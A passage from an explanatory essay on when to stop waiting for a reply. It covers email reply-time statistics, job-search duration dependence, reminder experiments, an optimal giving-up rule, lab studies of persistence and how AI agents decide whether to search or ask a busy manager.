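So this model is another case of sorting, but among requests to one person instead of among people. In Barabási's own mathematical treatment, too, a task of priority $x$ has a constant chance of being done at each step, proportional to $x^\gamma$, so its average wait is 1 divided by that chance. The power law comes from averaging over priorities, and its exponent approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows and the person follows priorities more strictly.

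The model leaves out a good deal, including differences in how long tasks take, though Barabási found no correlation between the size of an email and the time one user took to answer it. He acknowledges that the very high share of tasks done immediately may be an artefact, but points out that people do delete or answer most emails right away. He also assumes that the task list has a fixed length, arguing that people can keep only a few tasks in mind.

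### Requests that sink

If the list can grow, a request can move down it. Barabási considers a queueing model, published by Cobham in 1954, in which the rate at which tasks arrive can differ from the rate at which the person completes them. Waiting times follow a power law only if the two rates are equal, and the exponent is then 3/2 instead of 1. Barabási rejects the model for email because the rates are not equal for most of the users in his data, but Vázquez and colleagues use it to explain the exponents for Darwin's and Einstein's letters.

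Take the least important request on such a list, with one other task ahead of it. At each step, either a new task arrives ahead of it or the person completes one, with equal probability. The request gets its turn when nothing is left ahead of it. The chance of this is 1/2 at the first step. If it doesn't happen then, the chance is 1/4 at the third step, 1/6 at the fifth and 1/100 at the 99th. (It can't happen at an even-numbered step.)

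Here the chance falls because the request's position gets worse. Requests still waiting after the first step have two tasks ahead of them, while the 8% still waiting after 99 steps have about 13 on average. Even a sender who knew the recipient and the importance of the request perfectly would see the chance of an answer fall.

If new tasks arrive faster than the person completes them, the list grows without limit and the person never gets to some requests. With a 55% chance of a new arrival at each step and a 45% chance of a completion, the person never gets to 18% of the requests that start with one task ahead of them.

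Most email programs show the newest messages first, so an unanswered message moves down the list as others arrive. Kalman and colleagues suggest that people who receive too many messages either respond at once or put a message aside and rarely return to it. They found some support for this in the Enron data, where employees who sent more replies also tended to send a larger share of them within a day. The correlation was only 0.19, though, and the number of replies sent is an imperfect measure of overload. They also point out that the average reply took 1.6 hours on Google Answers, where a quick answer earned money, and 29 hours at Enron. But a paid question service differs from office email in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about why people neglect old messages.

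Delay may also make a reply harder to write. Kalman and colleagues report initial findings that late replies are more likely to contain an apology or an explanation. Someone who owes an apology as well as an answer might put both off, though the researchers did not test this.

### Requests that never get an answer

A request that nobody will ever answer has a hazard of zero, so it remains in the pool while all the others leave. If $q$ is the never-answered share and $S(t)$ is the survival function of the rest, then the probability that no answer will ever come, given silence up to time $t$, is

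$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,S(t)}.$$

The table applies this to the email fit.

| Silence so far | Never-answered share of 1% | Share of 10% | Share of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 19% | 48% |
| 1 day | 10% | 56% | 83% |
| 1 week | 37% | 87% | 96% |

If 10% of requests are never answered, the chance of a reply in the next hour after a week of silence is 0.08%, compared with 0.6% if every request is eventually answered. After a long silence, the share of requests that are never answered affects this chance more than the shape of the reply-time curve does. But that share is usually less well known, because most studies of reply times leave out unanswered messages.

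Kalman and colleagues propose that if no reply has come after ten times the average reply time, one can be more than 95% confident that none will. They base this rule on the finding that at most 4% of replies took longer than that. Under the email fit, the threshold is eight days.

After someone has waited ten times the average, the chance of a reply depends on how many replies take longer than that, compared with how many messages never get one. The rule is based only on the first number. Kalman and colleagues counted only messages that got a reply, so the second can't be calculated from their data. If every message eventually got a reply, the chance of one after ten times the average would still be 100%. Under the email fit, 1.5% of replies take longer than eight days, so 95% confidence that no reply will come requires that at least 22% of messages never get one. If 3% of replies take longer,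 as at Enron, that share must be at least 36%.

They call the rule conservative because response rates are usually below 100% and some of the latest replies aren't answers at all. One Enron employee "replied" to an email after 109 days to ask for his mother's phone number, probably to avoid typing her address. They also warn against using the rule for someone returning from a holiday. The rule may well be about right for channels where people ignore many messages, but the 95% should not be taken as a measured figure.

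### Evidence from job applications

If a record of reply times has only one wait for each person, one can't tell sorting from real decline without assuming something about the form of the hazards. Economists have known this since work by Heckman and Singer in 1984, because they face the same problem with unemployment. The longer people have been out of work, the less likely they are to find a job in the next month. This may be because the most employable people find jobs first (dynamic selection), or because a long spell of unemployment harms a person's chances (true duration dependence).

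In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) sent fictitious résumés to real job advertisements in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas and recorded which résumés got a callback for an interview. To remove sorting, they had a computer choose at random whether each applicant was employed and, if not, how long they had been out of work, from 1 to 36 months. Applicants with long and short gaps were therefore alike on average in everything else, so any difference in callbacks had to come from the gap itself.

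*Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, reports a final sample of 12,054 résumés for 3,040 job openings. The researchers sent four résumés to each opening and tracked voicemails and emails for six weeks. About 4.7% of the résumés got a callback. The rate fell from roughly 7% for applicants unemployed for one month to 4% for those unemployed for eight, and stayed level after that.

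This is good evidence that real decline exists, though its likely cause also involves sorting. Kroft and colleagues think that employers treat a long gap as a sign that other employers have already turned the applicant down for reasons a résumé doesn't show. The fall was steeper in cities with low unemployment, where a long gap is more suspicious. This fits their explanation better than the idea that skills fade. The recipient of an old request might reason similarly and assume that someone else has dealt with it.

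A decline in the callback rate from 7% to 4% over seven months is about 8% a month. The observed job-finding rate falls by about 20% a month over the first six months, according to He and Kircher. If both figures applied to the same people, and if fewer callbacks meant proportionally fewer jobs, the real decline in callbacks would account for less than half of the fall in job finding.

The fall in callbacks as unemployment lengthens probably affects job finding less than its size suggests. Jarosch and Pilossoph, in *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, built a model of the labour market that reproduces the fall seen in experiments. They found only a modest effect on finding a job, because a lost interview matters only if it would have led to one. *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (2025), which uses job seekers' own activity reports,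 likewise concludes that many of the interviews that long-term unemployed people miss would not have produced an offer.

Studies that estimate the split directly also find that sorting dominates. Bhagia (2023), in *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, compared workers who had received different lengths of notice before a layoff. Workers with longer notice had more time to find a job before unemployment began, so by any given week the two groups had gone through different amounts of sorting. She found that the fall in the exit rate over the first 48 weeks came mainly from the changing mix of people. An individual's chance of leaving unemployment fell at first, then rose until benefits ran out, even as the overall exit rate fell, and then stayed steady.

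In *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021) asked how much job seekers differ in their chances of finding work. Job seekers' own estimates of their chances predicted who would find a job, so the researchers could use them to measure these differences, which explained most of the observed decline in job finding as unemployment went on. Job seekers did not lower their estimates the longer they were unemployed, and the long-term unemployed were especially overoptimistic. People waiting for a reply may make the same mistake.

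These findings apply only partly to an unanswered message. The callback experiment shows how an unemployed person's history affects a series of new applications, which isn't quite the same as a single request losing its place as it ages. The proportions don't transfer either, because they depend on how much people differ in each setting.

A sender can rule out sorting between people by studying many past requests to the same person, but sorting among requests remains. Comparing a person only with themselves can also bias the results. *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (2025) simulated job seekers whose true chances were known, then applied the standard method of comparing each person with themselves over time. The method recovered the trend in the number of applications well but was largely inaccurate for callbacks. One likely reason is that success tends to end the record, so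 a person's callbacks cluster at the end of it and their chances seem to improve with time.

### Reminders

How much a reminder helps depends on why the request went unanswered. If newer messages have buried the request, a reminder puts it back on top. At best, the request becomes as likely to be answered as a new one. After a day of silence, that would raise the chance of a reply in the next hour from 2.9% to 54% under the email fit. If the recipient is slow or away, the chance stays at 2.9%. For a low-priority request, the effect is between these two, since a reminder may convince the recipient that the request matters more than they thought.

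Randomised trials of reminders are therefore also evidence about the causes. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest effect, from a test of automatic reminders on pull requests at Microsoft. The system predicted how long each pull request should take and treated it as overdue after that. Over nine months, the trial randomly assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests from 147 code repositories to one of three groups.

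| Group | Pull requests | Average time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 hours |
| Basic reminder | 4,117 | 112.6 hours |
| Reminder aimed at whoever was holding things up | 4,383 | 77.7 hours |

The basic reminder cut the average wait by 43%, and the targeted one cut it by 61%. These averages include the time before a reminder could have gone out, which should be about the same in every group, so the reminders must have cut the remaining wait by even larger percentages.

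Many of these pull requests must have been waiting for someone who had lost track of them or put them off, because a reminder comment could hardly have had this effect if most of the delay had come from people who were slow by nature. One developer confirmed that a pull request had sat untouched while he did other work, and he completed it within hours of the reminder.

The result should be read with some caution because a pull request also counts as closed when its author abandons it, so some of the gain may have come from people giving up on changes sooner. That helps keep a project tidy, but it isn't the answer the author wanted. The aimed reminders also differed in both timing and recipient, because the system held them back for at least 24 hours if there had been recent activity. The trial can't show which change made the difference.

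The developers' reactions suggest that it mattered who received the reminder. Of those who gave a verdict on the basic reminder, 53% rejected it. Several pull request authors complained that they already knew the request was late and were waiting for a reviewer. When the reminder went to the person holding things up, nearly four in five verdicts were favourable. The remaining complaints came from cases where one would expect a reminder to fail. One developer was on vacation, and another was waiting for a different pull request to go through first.

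Meta (2022) reports a similar experiment with a tool called Nudgebot. When a code change has waited unusually long, Nudgebot picks the reviewers most likely to respond and sends them a chat message with the context and buttons for acting on it immediately. The average time in review fell by 7%, and the share of changes that waited more than three days fell by 12%. These effects are smaller than Microsoft's, but they were measured across all changes, most of which never needed a reminder. The median review at Meta already took only a few hours.

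Meta also tried to prevent delays with a tool that shows reviewers another waiting change as soon as they finish one. Review actions per day rose 17% after the tool was introduced, which is consistent with the idea that people neglect requests partly because they don't see them. Pressure to answer quickly can lead to careless approvals, so Meta tracks how long reviewers spend looking at the code.

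A sender can also learn from whether a reminder is answered. Suppose that after a day of silence, the sender thinks it equally likely that the request is buried or that the recipient is slow. A reminder makes a buried request as likely to be answered as a new one, but it has no effect on a slow recipient. If the reminder goes unanswered for an hour, the probability that the request was buried drops from 50% to 32%. After a day, it drops to 13%, and asking someone else is likely to do more good than sending a second reminder.

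## When further waiting stops being worth its cost

A sender who has had no reply can go on waiting or do something else, such as asking another person or making a guess. The falling hazard leads to an argument that the sender should stop at some point:

1. As the silence continues, the hazard falls towards zero.
2. Each hour of waiting costs the same amount, $c$.
3. The reply is worth a fixed amount $V$ more than the best permitted alternative.
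4. So after some time, further waiting costs more than its expected gain.

The alternative must be one the agent is permitted to take. An assistant who needs approval for a payment can't pay without it, so the best permitted alternative may be to ask another manager. $V$ is then the advantage of the reply over asking that manager.

### The giving-up rule

In a short time $dt$, the chance of a reply is $h(t)\,dt$, so the expected gain from waiting is $h(t)V\,dt$ and the cost is $c\,dt$. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile while

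$$h(t)\,V > c.$$

The same rule follows from comparing whole plans. Suppose the sender decides, when the request goes out, to stop at time $s$ if no reply has come. This $s$ is the *giving-up time*. The reply comes before then with probability $1 - S(s)$, and the average time spent waiting is the area under the survival function up to $s$. The expected net gain is therefore

$$G(s) = V\,[1 - S(s)] - c\int_0^s S(u)\,du,$$

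and its slope is

$$G'(s) = S(s)\,[h(s)V - c].$$

If the hazard falls throughout, the bracket can change sign only once, from positive to negative. The net gain rises until the hazard drops to $c/V$ and falls after that, so the best time to give up is when the hazard reaches $c/V$. If the hazard tends to zero, that time always comes, however valuable the reply is.

With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the wait is memoryless, so the bracket never changes sign. The sender should wait indefinitely if $\lambda V$ exceeds $c$, and shouldn't wait at all if it is less than $c$.

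Suppose a sender would wait up to 100 hours for a reply that was certain to come. That sender should give up once the hazard falls to 1% per hour. In the email fit, this happens after about 3.7 days, when only 3% of requests are still open. Fitting the mean and standard deviation of the Yahoo data instead gives 3.9 days.

| Value of the reply, in hours of waiting cost | Hazard at which to give up, per hour | Giving-up time |
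|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 53 days |

In the last three rows, the giving-up time is within a factor of two of $V/c$, so a sender could do reasonably well by stopping once the waiting has cost as much as the reply is worth. This rule works because the email fit's hazard is roughly $1/t$ over that range. For a Pareto distribution, the giving-up time is exactly $\alpha V/c$, provided that it comes after the shortest possible reply time. The 53-day figure depends on the far tail, where the fit is least reliable.

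The exact moment matters less than one might expect. The next table compares several plans for the reply worth 100 hours.

| Giving-up time | Chance of a reply by then | Average time spent waiting | Net gain, in hours of waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 54% | 0.6 hours | 53 |
| 1 day | 91% | 4.4 hours | 87 |
| 3.7 days | 97% | 7.6 hours | 89 |
| 1 week | 98% | 9.4 hours | 89 |
| 30 days | 99.6% | 13 hours | 86 |
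| Never | 100% | 19 hours | 81 |

Giving up at any time between a day and a month gives an average result within about three hours of the best. That average covers all requests, though, and few are still open after a week. Someone whose request is still open then would wait another 24 days on average for the reply, or more than 570 hours for a reply worth 100 hours.

### Why the full expected wait is the wrong comparison

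A sender who uses the simpler rule of stopping once the expected further wait outweighs the value of the reply may give up too early. Under the email fit, the expected further wait reaches 100 hours after only nine hours of silence, so this sender would give up on the first day.

That is much too early, because the sender can keep waiting and still give up before the longest waits. After nine hours of silence, a sender who plans to give up at 3.7 days has an 82% chance of getting the reply and will wait 30 more hours on average, for a net gain of 52 hours. Waiting forever from the same point would have a net gain of about zero, because the long waits for the few very slow replies would cancel out the gain from the others.

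Before sending the request, the sender can work out how long to wait for an answer. Someone who stops waiting on the fourth day may have planned to do so from the start, even if they may seem to have changed their mind.

### If the hazard doesn't fall far enough

The first premise is stronger than necessary. For the argument to hold, the hazard only has to fall below $c/V$ and stay there, though it may not do even that.

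The density $1/t$ with an exponential cutoff at 2.2 days, for example, has a hazard that never falls below 1.9% per hour. For a reply worth 100 hours, the threshold is 1% per hour, so an agent following the rule would never give up. This curve and the email fit are nearly impossible to tell apart on the first day, but they lead to very different decisions on the fourth.

Including requests that are never answered removes most of the difference between the two curves' giving-up times. If 10% of requests are never answered, the giving-up time is about 30 hours under the email fit and 41 hours under the curve with a cutoff.

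### If the hazard rises again

The simple rule is based only on the next moment, so it fails when the chance of a reply is about to rise. A sender who followed it literally would give up immediately after pressing "send", because nobody can read and answer an email in the first second.

Nights are a more serious problem for the rule. Suppose someone who works from nine to five gets a request at 4 p.m. on Tuesday and hasn't answered by 5 p.m. The hazard is now zero until morning, so under the rule the sender should stop waiting. But if the email fit applies to working hours, the chance of a reply by the end of Wednesday is 64%, and the sender would wait about 20 hours on average. If a reply is worth 100 hours, the expected net gain from waiting is more than 40 hours.

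The sender therefore has to compare whole future intervals. Further waiting is worthwhile if there is any length of time $s$ for which

$$V\left[1 - \frac{S(t+s)}{S(t)}\right] > \frac{c}{S(t)}\int_t^{t+s} S(u)\,du.$$

The left side is the expected gain from waiting up to $s$ longer, and the right side is the expected cost. If the hazard only falls, this gives the same answer as the simple rule, because when the next moment isn't worth waiting for, no later one is either.

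On a Friday at 5 p.m., the two sides of the same calculation are almost equal, because 64 hours would pass before the recipient was back at work. This assumes that an hour's delay does as much harm on a Sunday as on a Tuesday. If delay on nights and weekends does no harm, the sender can leave those hours out of both sides and use the simple rule with all times in working hours.

### If waiting is free

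When $c$ is zero, an agent following the rule never stops waiting, even if the expected wait grows without bound. For example, someone who has asked a friend to recommend a book and is happily reading another one loses nothing by leaving the question open for a year.

Only costs that would end when the sender gives up count towards $c$. If a project is running late for other reasons, the delay isn't a cost of waiting for this reply. The cost can also change over time. A builder who asks in March what colour to paint a door in June loses nothing if two months pass without a reply, but may have a painter standing idle after three. The rule then uses the current cost, or the whole future cost if the cost is about to change.

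### If the value changes

The value of a reply can also change while the sender waits. If the reply in the 100-hour example loses its advantage steadily and is worthless after a week, the giving-up time under the email fit drops from 3.7 days to 2.3.

It also matters what happens to the alternative. Let $A(t)$ be the value of taking the alternative at time $t$, and let $V(t)$ be the advantage of a reply over it at that time. Repeating the derivation gives the condition

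$$h(t)\,V(t) > c - A'(t).$$

If the alternative is getting worse, $A'$ is negative and the loss adds to what the sender loses by waiting. For example, a colleague who could answer the question instead may be about to go on holiday. Once they leave, the original reply becomes more valuable because it no longer has a good substitute, but that hardly benefits the sender, so the sender should decide before the colleague goes.

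A rising $V$ can remove the giving-up time. If the hazard is $\alpha/t$ and $V$ grows in proportion to $t$, the expected gain per hour stays constant, and the sender should either wait forever or not wait at all.

### Two mistakes

Having already waited for an email reply is usually no reason to expect it soon. It is a reason when the wait has a known upper limit, as with a parcel that will arrive between noon and four. Under the email fit, the expected further wait after 18 hours is six days. A sender who knows only that replies take 19 hours on average might instead expect theirs in about an hour.

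A single average makes this mistake easy because it leaves out how widely the times vary. In *How Do People Respond to Wait Time Distributions?*, Kagan (2026) lists the forms that information about waits takes in practice: a single figure (usually the mean), a range, a percentile or a fuller picture of the distribution. An email sender would learn much more from "half within an hour, nine in ten within a day" than from "19 hours".

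The other mistake is to keep waiting because one has already waited so long, which economists call the sunk cost fallacy. After three days, the cost of those days is gone whether or not the sender continues, so the slope $G'(s)$ has no term for it. The time already waited matters only for what it implies about the future. For email, it implies that a reply soon is unlikely, so senders often have the least reason to continue when they feel most committed.

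Having already wasted enough time is an equally bad reason to stop, though it tends to lead to the right action when an imminent reply becomes less likely as the wait goes on.

McGuire and Kable (2016) argue in *Deciding to Curtail Persistence* that people can err as easily by waiting too long, because of sunk costs, as by waiting too little. There is some evidence that sunk costs also affect animals. In *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, mice could quit partway through a wait. The longer they had already waited, the more likely they were to continue, even after the researchers accounted for the time left. This effect appeared when the waits on offer ranged up to 30 seconds, but not when they ranged up to 15.

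### Predicting the remaining delay

It can make sense to start waiting and then give up if the expected remaining wait grows as time passes. In the marshmallow test, the best-known experiment on giving up, a child can have a small treat now or a better one if they wait for the experimenter to come back. Many children start to wait and then take the small treat. Psychologists have often treated this as a failure of self-control, and it looks inconsistent because the small treat was available from the beginning. But the children don't know when the experimenter will return, and the longer they have waited, the longer they may expect the remaining wait to be.

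McGuire and Kable's *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (2013) tested whether people have such expectations. In several of the domains tested, people gave longer estimates of the remaining wait when more time had already passed, so people don't always make the first mistake. The paper also uses these beliefs to build a simple model that accounts for differences between children in the marshmallow test. The model's fit makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that the children reasoned this way, since some may have stopped waiting because they were hungry.

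Other research has found similar sensitivity to the distribution of delays. *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* (McGuire and Kable, 2011) describes a survey in which people predicted total durations from the time elapsed, such as the length of a film that had been running for 110 minutes. Their answers were mostly consistent with the true distributions. Pigeons also adjusted how often they responded for a reward according to whether its hazard was rising, constant or falling.

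### Waiting for money

The 2011 paper also reports an experiment on whether people act on such knowledge. McGuire and Kable use email replies as an everyday example of heavy-tailed delays, and they recreated this pattern with delays measured in seconds.

Forty participants in a New Jersey shopping mall each had ten minutes to earn as much as possible. A light came on, and participants who waited until it went out received 15 cents. At any time they could take 1 cent instead and move on. A new light came on two seconds later.

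For half the participants, every delay between 0 and 12 seconds was equally likely. The other half faced a heavy-tailed distribution in which a quarter of delays were under 0.8 seconds, half were under 3.6, and some lasted up to 90. Neither group knew its distribution in advance.

In the first group, the best plan was to wait for every reward, which would earn about $11.25. In the second group, a participant could earn at least that much by giving up after some fixed time between 1.4 and 3.4 seconds, while waiting for every reward would have earned only about $6 by the same formula.

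The cost of waiting here is the money that a participant could be earning from the next lights, which is about 1.9 cents per second with the best plan. The large reward is worth 14 cents more than quitting, so under the rule, the participant should give up when the hazard falls to 1.9/14, or about 14% per second. For the heavy-tailed delays, this happens after 2.1 seconds, within the range that maximises earnings.

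The evenly spread delays are another case where the simple rule fails because the hazard rises. At the start of each wait, the hazard is below the threshold, at 1/12, or about 8% per second. Someone who applied the rule from moment to moment would take the 1 cent every time and earn $3. But the hazard passes the threshold after four or five seconds, and after eleven seconds the reward is certain to come within one more.

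The participants learned quickly, and the groups began to differ within about the first minute. Over the first 11 seconds of a wait, the typical participant was willing to wait 9.7 seconds on average when delays were evenly spread and 3.3 seconds when they were heavy-tailed. The gap remained without the lights that participants abandoned within a second, so people in the heavy-tailed group were also giving up on waits they had begun.

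Participants did less well when giving up was the right plan, with median earnings of $7.29 for heavy-tailed delays and $10.69 for evenly spread ones. McGuire and Kable suggest that this is partly because people facing heavy-tailed delays can quit too soon or wait too long, whereas with evenly spread delays the only error is to quit too soon. Several participants in the heavy-tailed group also stayed very patient throughout. The task gave everyone dozens of attempts and quick feedback, so people who send an important request a few times a year probably learn much more slowly.

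McGuire and Kable (2012) reported further experiments in *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience*. The conditions had equal possible reward rates, but persisting was the better strategy in one and giving up was better in the other. Participants again adjusted their willingness to wait as they gained experience. Since the possible earnings were the same, the different delays probably caused the adjustment. *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence* describes substantial differences between people, both in how patient they are to begin with and in how readily they adapt to new delays.

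### Stress, hunger and waiting too long

Lempert, McGuire and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, gave a similar task to 120 people. A token became worth 10 cents after a random delay, and participants could discard it at any time to get a new one. The best strategy was to never give up when delays were spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds, but to give up after 2.22 seconds when delays were heavy-tailed.

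Half the participants held an arm in ice water for three minutes partway through the session. This raised their stress but had no overall effect on how long they waited or how well they matched their waiting to the delays. If waiting well depended mainly on willpower, stress might have made people less patient.

Of the 60 people who faced heavy-tailed delays, 55 were willing to wait longer on average than the best giving-up time of 2.22 seconds. This suggests that people persist too long when delays are heavy-tailed, but the measure somewhat exaggerates this tendency. The measure ran from 0 to 20 seconds, and most of that range is above 2.22, so even random behaviour would mostly have looked like excessive patience.

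In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) gave each participant both kinds of delay in alternating blocks, with tokens of different colours. The final sample was 48 people who had not eaten for four hours. The delays were the same as in the shopping-mall experiment, and the best time to give up was 2.13 seconds for heavy-tailed delays and 12 seconds for the other kind. At any point in a wait, participants quit at 3.05 times the rate when delays were heavy-tailed (95% confidence interval 2.89 to 3.22).

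Fung and colleagues attribute this to the higher reward rate that was possible with heavy-tailed delays, since people give up more by waiting when they could earn more elsewhere. But the best plan earned $5.70 per block with heavy-tailed delays and $5.58 with evenly spread ones. The falling hazard is the more likely explanation, because a 2% difference in earnings seems unlikely to triple the rate of quitting, and the 2012 experiments found less persistence with heavy-tailed delays even when possible earnings were equal.

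Between some blocks, half of the participants drank water and the other half drank a sweet drink with calories. With heavy-tailed delays, the sweet-drink group quit at a rate about 12% higher than the water group. They also earned more, 1.78 cents per second compared with 1.64. This is only one comparison between two small groups, but it fits the idea that most people were waiting too long.

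## AI agents with a help request pending

An AI agent can apply the giving-up rule by calculation, but only if it tracks how long it has waited, when the recipient could have answered, and what the wait is delaying.

An agent can easily lose track of the time since it asked. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to contact people. For requests that aren't urgent, the agent saves its state, sends the message and shuts down until a reply restarts it. The proposal sets no time limit for a reply, so an agent that only a reply can restart will wait forever if none comes. A timer would fix this by restarting the agent at intervals to compare the current time with the time of the request.

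The agent also needs to know the recipient's working hours. Under A2H, each person has a record with their time zone and current status (available, busy or offline), which would let an agent exclude nights and absences when it measures how long a request has gone unanswered.

How much of an agent's work stops while it waits depends on the type of request. In A2H, a request for permission stops the agent completely, a request for clarification pauses only the line of work that needs the answer, and a notification pauses nothing. Many agents also do background work that can tolerate a delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 agent systems in production or pilot use, and 15 of them could work asynchronously. But agents often need people. Of the deployed systems in the accompanying survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

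Planning around the average reply time works well for a new request but badly for one that has gone unanswered for a while. Under the email fit, the average is 19 hours, and 90% of replies arrive by then. After a day of silence, the chance of a reply in the next 19 hours is only 36%, and after a week it is 10%. An agent that keeps moving the rest of its schedule back by 19 hours will probably have to do so many times.

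### Searching while the question is pending

An agent with a pending question can often look for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues model the choice of whether to look with the example of a manager who has delegated several purchases to agents. Each agent lacks one specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, and the records of earlier orders may contain it.

Time is divided into periods. In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the specification, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If a search succeeds before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available in each period with probability $a$ and answers at most one question per period.

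There are four costs:

- $w$ for each period in which a task is unfinished
- $c$ for each search
- $\kappa$ for interrupting the manager with a question
- $\eta$ for the manager's time in answering it

A question that the agent withdraws in time costs only $\kappa$.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the specification, and $\alpha$ the chance that a single search finds it if they do. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

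$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

The manager's silence doesn't make a quick answer less likely here. Because the agents know $a$, the expected further wait for a lone question is always $1/a$ periods, however long the agent has already waited.

Wang and colleagues show that a single agent with no other work left needs only two thresholds, both on the number of failed searches. One determines when it stops searching and asks. The other determines when it stops searching with the question already pending. In that case, it should search whenever the manager is unavailable and

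$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

The left side is the expected saving from one more search. If the search succeeds, the manager doesn't have to answer, and the task finishes $1/a$ periods sooner on average.

The table works this out for $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$, $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
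| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 |

If a search costs 0.1, an agent with a question pending stops searching after five failures. When the agent asks depends on $\kappa$, the cost of interrupting the manager. If $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits. It asks after one failed search if $\kappa$ is 3, after three if $\kappa$ is 8, and after six if $\kappa$ is 60. In the last case, it searches more before asking than it would with a question pending, because a successful search would still avoid the large interruption cost.

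An agent with other work can do better by asking sooner than an idle agent would, because an answer that arrives while it is working causes no delay, whereas a search would displace the work. Suppose $w$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$ are all 1, $c$ is 0.1, $a$ and $p$ are both 0.5, and a single search always finds the specification if it is in the records. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so it needs the manager half the time. An agent with one period of other work should ask immediately, then do its other work if the manager is available and search if not. The manager then answers 75% of the time.

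The agent with other work does better to ask before searching only if it can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question. Allowing withdrawal reduces its expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the manager answers more often. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

### Several agents and one manager

When several agents share the manager, each answer delays the others. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the manager is always available. Task A is urgent, but its specification is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its specification is probably missing from them. With only these tasks, the manager should answer A's question first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 instead of 6.135. If there is also a task C that only the manager can resolve, the manager should start with B, for a cost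 of 7.360 instead of 7.650. A's agent can search the records in the meantime, and if it finds the specification, the manager is free to answer C. So no method that scores each question separately can always order them correctly.

Finding the best plan exactly is practical only for a few tasks, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. The *Pairwise Coordination Policy* avoids this by solving each task alone and each pair of tasks that share the manager. If $V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task $i$ alone and $V_{ij}$ is the lowest expected cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ together, then sharing the manager costs this pair

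$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j.$$

For example, suppose two tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, neither has other work left, and only the manager can resolve them. With $a = 0.5$, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so $\Delta_{ij} = 2$. The policy's estimate of total future cost is the sum of all the $V_i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$. In each period, the agents follow the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

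The estimate is exact when at most two specifications are still missing. If searches can no longer succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above in the worst case.

They compared it with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

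| Rule | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask about the most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 30.6% |
| Do other work first, search once, and ask only if that fails | 28.7% |

Most of this saving comes from weighing searching against asking. A simpler policy that does this but ignores the pairwise costs of competing for the manager was only 1.24% above the optimum on average. The pairwise costs matter more with more agents. In simulations of larger groups, accounting for them saved 2.3% relative to the simpler policy with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

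Wang and colleagues also had agents based on an OpenAI language model carry out the purchasing tasks, with ten groups of four tasks in each of four settings. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other policies in one. Its advantage over the simpler policy was largest, at 11.2%, when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive. The standard deviation across groups was 27.2%, so ten groups are too few to measure this advantage precisely. The agents made no errors, which is evidence that agents can carry out the policy. The manager was a script whose availability followed the model, so the trial is not evidence that people reply in this way.

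In practice, an agent would have to estimate the manager's availability. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy a value of $a$ that was 0.2 too low, its average gap to the optimum rose from 0.10% to 0.74%, and its worst gap from 1.76% to 10.26%. They suggest updating the estimate from the manager's observed check-ins, but leave that to future work.

### Learning from silence

In the simplest case of such learning, one agent has one question, and the person answers it as soon as they are available. The calculation below extends Wang and colleagues' model and isn't in their paper.

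Suppose that the person is available in each period with the same probability $a$, as before, but the agent doesn't know $a$. It starts with a *Beta(2,2) prior*, in which the density of $a$ is proportional to $a(1-a)$. This prior is centred on one half and treats values near 0 and 1 as unlikely. Each silent period has probability $1-a$, so after $k$ of them the density is proportional to

$$a(1-a)^{k+1}.$$

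The average of $a$ under this density is the chance of a reply in the next period:

$$\frac{2}{k+4}.$$

For a given $a$, the expected further wait is $1/a$ periods, counting the one in which the reply comes. Averaging this over the same density gives

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-a)^{k+1}\,da}{\int_0^1 a(1-a)^{k+1}\,da} = k + 3.$$

| Silent periods so far | Chance of a reply in the next period | Expected further wait, in periods | Periods until the chance of a reply reaches one half |
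|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 40% | 4 | 2 |
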